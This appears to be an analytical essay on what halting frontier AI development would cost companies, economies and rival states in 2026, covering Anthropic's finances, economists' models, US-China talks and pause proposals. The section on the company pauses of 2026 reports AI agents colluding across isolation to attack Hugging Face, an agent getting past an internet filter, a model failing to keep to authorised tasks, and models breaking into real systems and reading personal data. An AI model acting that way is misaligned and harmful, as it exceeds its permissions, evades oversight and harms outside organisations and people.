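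Payments that a company cannot cancel raise the cost of a halt, because the company owes them even if its sales stop growing. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In October Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* put the payments that Anthropic could not escape at $417 billion or more, and reported that the total could nearly double counting contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned. Anthropic can cancel a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI subsidiary at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it owes most of its minimum payments of $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the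 computers.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic could survive a one-year training halt even on harsh assumptions. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. If its revenue and other costs stayed at that level for a year and the whole $69.8 billion were added to its costs, it would lose about $72 billion. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from its share sale. A halt of several years would probably force it to renegotiate or default on the more than $800 billion of commitments that would remain.

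The calculation assumes that customers keep buying, but most of them are free to stop. In the first half of 2026, 83 per cent of Anthropic's revenue depended on how much customers used its models, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors it could run short of cash and risk defaulting on its financing if growth slowed while its infrastructure costs stayed fixed.

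Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. If it stopped alone, its existing models would be nearly worthless after six months, because customers would move to a rival's newer model. If every company stopped, customers would have no newer model to move to, and a year-old model would do the same work as it does today. Much of the loss from stopping alone is therefore L, the loss to rivals, and a reciprocal halt would remove most of it.

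A reciprocal halt would still hurt the leading companies. Models that anyone can download trail the best paid-access models by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak. If every company had to stop at the same level, the makers of downloadable models would soon catch up, and the leaders could no longer charge more for being ahead. Prices have already fallen steeply, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September. Lower prices hurt shareholders but help customers, so the economy as a whole would lose less than the companies.

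Company boards differ in how they answer to shareholders. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public good as well as profit. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The prospectus makes the promise look more conditional. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will not slow the whole frontier on its own, and claims it will lose to its rivals unless its models speed up its research.

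### Economists' estimates

Estimates of what an economy would lose from slower AI vary widely because economists disagree about what AI will do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu predicted that it would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. If so, a one-year delay would lower productivity by less than 0.1 per cent. He assumed that companies could profitably automate only about 5 per cent of the work in the economy within the decade. AI has improved so much since then that his figure is best treated as a low estimate.

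A halt might do more immediate damage through investment. Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to President Barack Obama, calculated that spending on computers and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. He added that other industries would have grown faster without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, with falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. A sudden halt could cause the same problems. A president would feel the effects of a recession within months but might never lose votes over slower productivity growth.

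Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked how much danger would justify stopping. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) he imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g but carries a probability δ of human extinction, and both the growth and the danger end when the society stops. If it uses AI for T years, its expected welfare is

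e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u is the benefit people get from a given level of consumption. The first factor is the probability of surviving, and the second is how well the survivors live. The society should stop when v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, reaches g/δ. In his main example AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, so the society should stop when v reaches 10. He puts v at about 6 today, and it rises as people grow richer.

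The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption always adds the same benefit, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people consume 55 times as much as today, but they have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists often assume, the society should stop after four or five years, with consumption up by a little over half and a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the threshold drops to 5, below today's v, so the society should never start.

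Jones models a society that stops AI for good, while campaigners mostly ask for a pause in which researchers make AI safer, but his figures can be adapted to that case. A year's delay would leave people with about 10 per cent less consumption in every later year. Since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1.7 percentage points (10 divided by 6). In an essay that Moran quotes, Amodei claimed in September that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" for safety research, it could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right and the danger is more than a few per cent, a year's pause is worthwhile even if it delays growth far faster than any rich country has known. It is not worthwhile if safety research would achieve little in that year.

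In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in 2020 to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3 per cent. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of output each year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if people care nothing for future generations.

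Both of Jones's calculations depend on a probability of extinction that nobody can measure, and they leave out rivals. They also add up the losses of everyone alive, while a decision-maker counts only a few of those losses. The calculations bear on R, the value placed on averting the harm. A president who believed even his cautious figures would have reason to accept a large commercial loss.

### The company pauses of 2026

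Two leading AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026 after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

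On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past the filter that kept it off the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing them and running them with access to tools, until it had better safeguards. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

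Anthropic's incidents occurred because a testing environment wrongly gave its models internet access. The Indian Express reports that four models entered real organisations' systems during exercises lasting about 10 to 34 hours, and that one gained administrator privileges and read someone's personal information. Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Separately, it delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month to protect the technology against theft.

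The public accounts do not separate the cost of these pauses from the companies' other costs. OpenAI's reported recurring revenue rose from over $40 billion in mid-August to nearly $70 billion in late September, though both figures are uncertain. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, much more slowly than in the second, and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to models that customers disliked and to strong competition from Astra, and Azhar expected payments to the company's foundation to cause a small loss. Neither blames the pauses. Investors knew about the delayed training when they bought the shares, which opened 34 per cent above the offer price.

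A frontier company can therefore stop part of its training for some weeks without visible harm to its sales, because customers keep paying for its existing models. Existing stockpiles made the nuclear halt less burdensome in the same way. But the companies that paused training chose the dates and scope themselves, stopped only the work that had alarmed them, and could restart when they liked. A month is also a large share of the lead a company can expect to hold. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors that did not adopt them, according to Yeni Şafak.

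The pauses also show that continuing is risky for companies. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that one serious incident at any leading company could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Campaigners had demanded such pauses for three years, but the companies paused within weeks of their own accidents. Protest may have made them more afraid of a backlash, though nothing they published shows this.

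### Local and state pauses on data centres

Opponents of data centres have won formal halts, mostly from towns and counties. In August 2025 the city council of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a secretive project near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months.

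Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, and few of them were trying to slow AI. A council that refuses a data centre gives up future tax revenue and some building work, but it loses nothing it already has. The developer can usually build in another county, so the country gives up very little and AI companies lose mainly time. These halts fit Premise 3 well, but they are weak evidence for it because councils were also under unusually strong pressure from residents, a few hundred of whom can unseat a councillor.

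Places that already depend on data centres make a better comparison. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest cluster of them, which pays a large part of the county's taxes. Residents complain about noise and power lines. In March 2025 the county's supervisors ended the automatic approval of new data centres on land zoned for them, so each project now needs a vote, but they did not stop construction. Luders's theory predicts this kind of partial concession from a target that would lose heavily whether it conceded or resisted.

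In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary statewide ban on large new data centres, of which the state had almost none. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, saying she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, which needed the jobs.

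## What a halt to frontier AI would cost rival states

The strategic half of Premise 4 is that a state that stopped frontier AI work would lose ground to a rival that carried on. The inequality represents this loss as L. In 1958 Eisenhower's scientists thought that a shared halt to nuclear tests would preserve an American lead, which would make L negative. The United States also leads in AI, but an AI lead may shrink during a halt, because a state that is behind can keep learning from what the leader has already built.

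### How a laggard catches up during a halt

In 1958, neither superpower could improve its hydrogen warheads much without test explosions, so a test ban kept both roughly where they were. A halt to AI training would still leave a lagging state several ways to advance.

A rival state could use known methods. Researchers publish many of their techniques, and a company's secret techniques become easier to rediscover once a product proves that they work. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without explaining its training in detail. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it claimed was about as good, and published its method.

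A rival state could also copy models. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation that requires only a customer's access. Chinese companies could therefore keep distilling American models as long as American companies kept selling access to them. Theft would be quicker still. A finished model is a set of files, so a spy who copied them would have the whole product, whereas a state that steals a warhead design still has to build the warhead.

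More chips would help China both during the halt and afterwards. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted these rentals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the American restrictions failed, China could accumulate chips throughout a halt and train a much larger model as soon as it ended.

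A simple formula shows what matters. Suppose the leader is G months ahead and stops completely for T months, while the laggard advances at a fraction s of the speed at which the leader used to move. At the end of the halt the lead is

G − sT

If the leader is 7 months ahead and halts for 12, a laggard moving at full speed ends up 5 months ahead, while one moving at half speed ends up 1 month behind. The outcome therefore depends on how fast a laggard moves once the leader stops producing anything new to copy. Copying can take it only to the leader's level. Going further takes original research, which is slower and more expensive, so the lead would probably shrink quickly at first and then more slowly. Nobody has tested this, because no leader has yet stopped for long.

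### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It gives each model a single score based on many tests, then measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of American ones.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones, whose makers sell only access, by four to eight months. Epoch AI's estimate of about four months is at the lower end of that range. This gap shows how long a few companies control a new capability. It affects whether a halt can hold at all, since no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The gap between countries is more directly relevant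 to L.

Both kinds of estimate are based on released models and their test scores. They leave out models that companies keep to themselves, such as the one OpenAI shelved in September, so the real American lead may be larger. They also don't measure how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run, or how well its army or factories use AI. The estimates for 2025 may also be out of date. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero says he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled so far ahead that China is no threat to Western dominance.

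Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer. If so, a seven-month lead represents more progress than it did two years ago, and the leader would lose more by letting rivals catch up.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

In the invented example earlier, a reciprocal halt reduced the loss to rivals to zero. With AI, that would depend on the terms of the halt.

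| | The leader stops alone | Both stop at their present levels | Both may build up to the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the lead | It drains and may reverse | It freezes | It shrinks towards zero |
| Who gives up more | The leader | The laggard | The leader |

In 1958 the State Department wanted the halt to nuclear testing shown in the middle column, and the Soviet Union accepted it although it was behind. Dulles supposed that Moscow already had the weapons it needed to attack the United States. A state that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more nuclear weapons. No one has defined how much AI would be enough in this sense, so a Chinese leader has less reason to accept second place. Beijing would have to give up a lot under the terms that would make a halt easy for Washington to accept.

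PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a ban in the United States, or even only in California, would be enough to stop the most advanced work, because China and other countries "seem pretty far behind" and could join a treaty later. By Epoch AI's estimate, they would have about seven months to join before China could catch up, or longer if China's progress slowed without a leader to copy. PauseAI's better argument is that a government that recognised AI as dangerous would have a strong interest in stopping other countries too. The United States similarly tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, although it kept its own.

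### The Trump administration's case for staying ahead

The Trump administration holds that no loss would be worse than losing the lead in AI. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, quotes Donald Trump saying in Ireland in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Bessent saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Trump repeated the point after he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, and he told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*).

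The best case for this view holds even if there is no single moment of victory. AI systems can already break into other organisations' computers, and Bessent argues that the best defence against attacks with Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Armies also want AI because it speeds up decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use it to act faster than its adversaries. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

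Higher stakes also make cheating harder to tolerate. In the invented example, a government that would lose 30 if its rival cheated could accept a reciprocal halt if it thought the chance of cheating was below one third. If it would lose 300, that chance would have to be below one in thirty. A president who believes what Trump says about winning would therefore need nearly perfect inspection to accept a halt.

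Two of the administration's decisions suggest a lower estimate of what is at stake. It still lets Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence. It would be unlikely to allow this if it thought a Chinese lead would outweigh everything else, though Bessent says that the Chinese have ordered few of the chips. Washington has also held back American models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

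The government therefore accepts commercial losses when it sees a danger to security. But these restrictions on release only kept powerful systems away from foreigners. The companies kept the systems and their know-how, so Washington gave up some sales without losing any of its lead. This is the kind of restraint we would expect if premise 3 is true.

### The case for a reciprocal, verified halt

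Many people who build AI now say that it may have to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to support joint work with other countries on the technical means and institutions for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* sums up their reasoning as the claim that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for coordination and did not ask for a slower pace yet. They were asking for a way to lower L before anyone has to decide whether to stop.

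Amodei went further in September. He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on safety can keep up, and he proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises.
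- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law forbids such agreements.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

The last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei wants a slowdown rather than a halt, and insists that it must not let China overtake. He therefore also wants tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation.

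The New Indian Express columnist objects that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Chip controls and better security would partly answer this objection, because they would lower s, the laggard's speed in the formula above, and give the leader more time. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" for safety research. If the leader stopped completely for a year, a seven-month lead would survive only if the laggard moved at less than about 58 per cent of the leader's former speed. For two years the limit is about 29 per cent. Slowing down instead of stopping, or having a larger lead, would allow more time, but an average Chinese delay of seven months leaves little room for a long American pause that China does not join.

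The columnist describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Two players decide whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these values, both pause, both race, both would like to pause but each fears that the other will not, or the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In the model, this last outcome can be avoided if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not by cutting its chip supply.

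This finding supports coordination but not Amodei's emphasis on chips. Chip controls may also make Beijing less willing to cooperate. Romero reports that Xi called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook" and that the state newspaper Global Times saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Their suspicion had some basis, since Amodei had said openly that the slowdown should keep China behind.

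In a November sequel, Amodei proposed five principles as a minimum for AI legislation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company is nevertheless racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. American laws alone would not stop countries from spurring each other on in the same way.

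### What the US-China talks have produced

Talks began on 20 September, when Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel at the White House later that month. They also announced what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese officials called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

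On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). By his account, Trump and Xi agreed nine days later in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

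In his own, more general summary, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

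Nothing agreed by the end of the Shenzhen summit limits the training or release of any model. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Shenzhen understanding extends an existing one. The understanding is shallow by the measure Downs and his co-authors apply to treaties, because both governments can still do nearly everything they would have done without it. Bessent made a similar point when he told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the summit, the US administration had tightened its chip controls despite Chinese protests.

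The alert channel may still matter more than the military understanding, though it requires very little. If Washington told Beijing about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have better evidence of the danger. In the Leuven model, such evidence makes a laggard willing to stop. Test-ban diplomacy also started with a technical question, whether inspectors could detect explosions.

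### The case that continuing costs more

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, holds that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, whichever country built it. If that is true, a government that stopped would give up no advantage worth having, and a rival that carried on would gain none.

In 2025 four MIRI researchers, led by Aaron Scher, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about one twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but supervised. Members would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into registered facilities, where inspectors could monitor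 their use. The treaty would also ban research that could bring superintelligence closer, since better methods let developers do more with less computing. Members could act against any country that tried to build superintelligence, if necessary by disabling its facilities.

People could keep using existing AI applications, so S, the part of the gain that survives, would remain large. The draft treaty's training ceiling is far below what leading companies in both countries already use, so China could not reach the American level through large training runs. Unless China stole or distilled American models, the gap would stay roughly the same. Washington would therefore give up less than the draft's severity suggests, but Beijing would have to believe in the danger before it agreed to stay behind the United States permanently.

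The danger MIRI describes also changes the left-hand side of the inequality. In the invented example, the cost of continuing was 50 whether or not the rival stopped. Suppose 30 of that was the government's own worry about the harm. If a rival's AI would cause the same harm, stopping alone would avert very little of it, and the pressure to stop would fall from 50 towards 20. A halt by both would avert most of the harm. When a danger crosses borders, a reciprocal halt therefore both lowers the cost of restraint and raises the value of stopping. Fallout worked the same way to a lesser extent, since a country that stopped testing still breathed the dust from its rivals' bombs.

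Jones did not account for rival states when he calculated how much danger would justify stopping AI development, but MIRI's draft treaty tries to. Its weakness is enforcement, because letting members disable another state's computers could start a war that a government might fear as much as AI. The treaty would need this threat especially where few people were convinced by the evidence of danger. Scher and his colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

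### What the three positions disagree about

This dispute depends more on what the lead is worth than on its size. Bauschard, who teaches and writes about AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how long it would last, how a marginally better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy, engineers and alliances should count for so little. The United States has led since 2023 without gaining any obvious hold over China. Those who believe in a decisive lead can answer that the decisive systems do not exist yet. But Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, we should assume that the United States will still control it, and that is harder for them to answer. Assuming AI that powerful makes both L and R enormous, so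 an official cannot consistently use the assumption only to argue for racing.

The administration's case would be much weaker if inspectors could reliably check a halt. The columnist points out that the 1963 test ban treaty covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He thinks a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei puts at the third of his four levels, would be even harder to check. Amodei concedes that companies may find ways around limits on the chips and power they use.

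PauseAI and MIRI answer that the hardware is easier to control than the software. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A coalition could therefore count new chips at the source, and inspectors inside data centres could check how they were being used. The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1961 stalled over visits to suspected test sites, and these inspections would require far more intrusive access. Controls would also work less well as China built its own chip industry. Amodei's embedded evaluators would be a first trial of such access, though only in American companies.

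Even with perfect inspection, whether states agreed to a halt would depend on how dangerous their officials thought AI was. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September. At the Shenzhen summit he called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said that people had to be careful with it. The change was small, and he still opposed any "globalist regulation". Xi speaks of safety risks more readily but has not offered to stop anything. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people may lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting until 2027.
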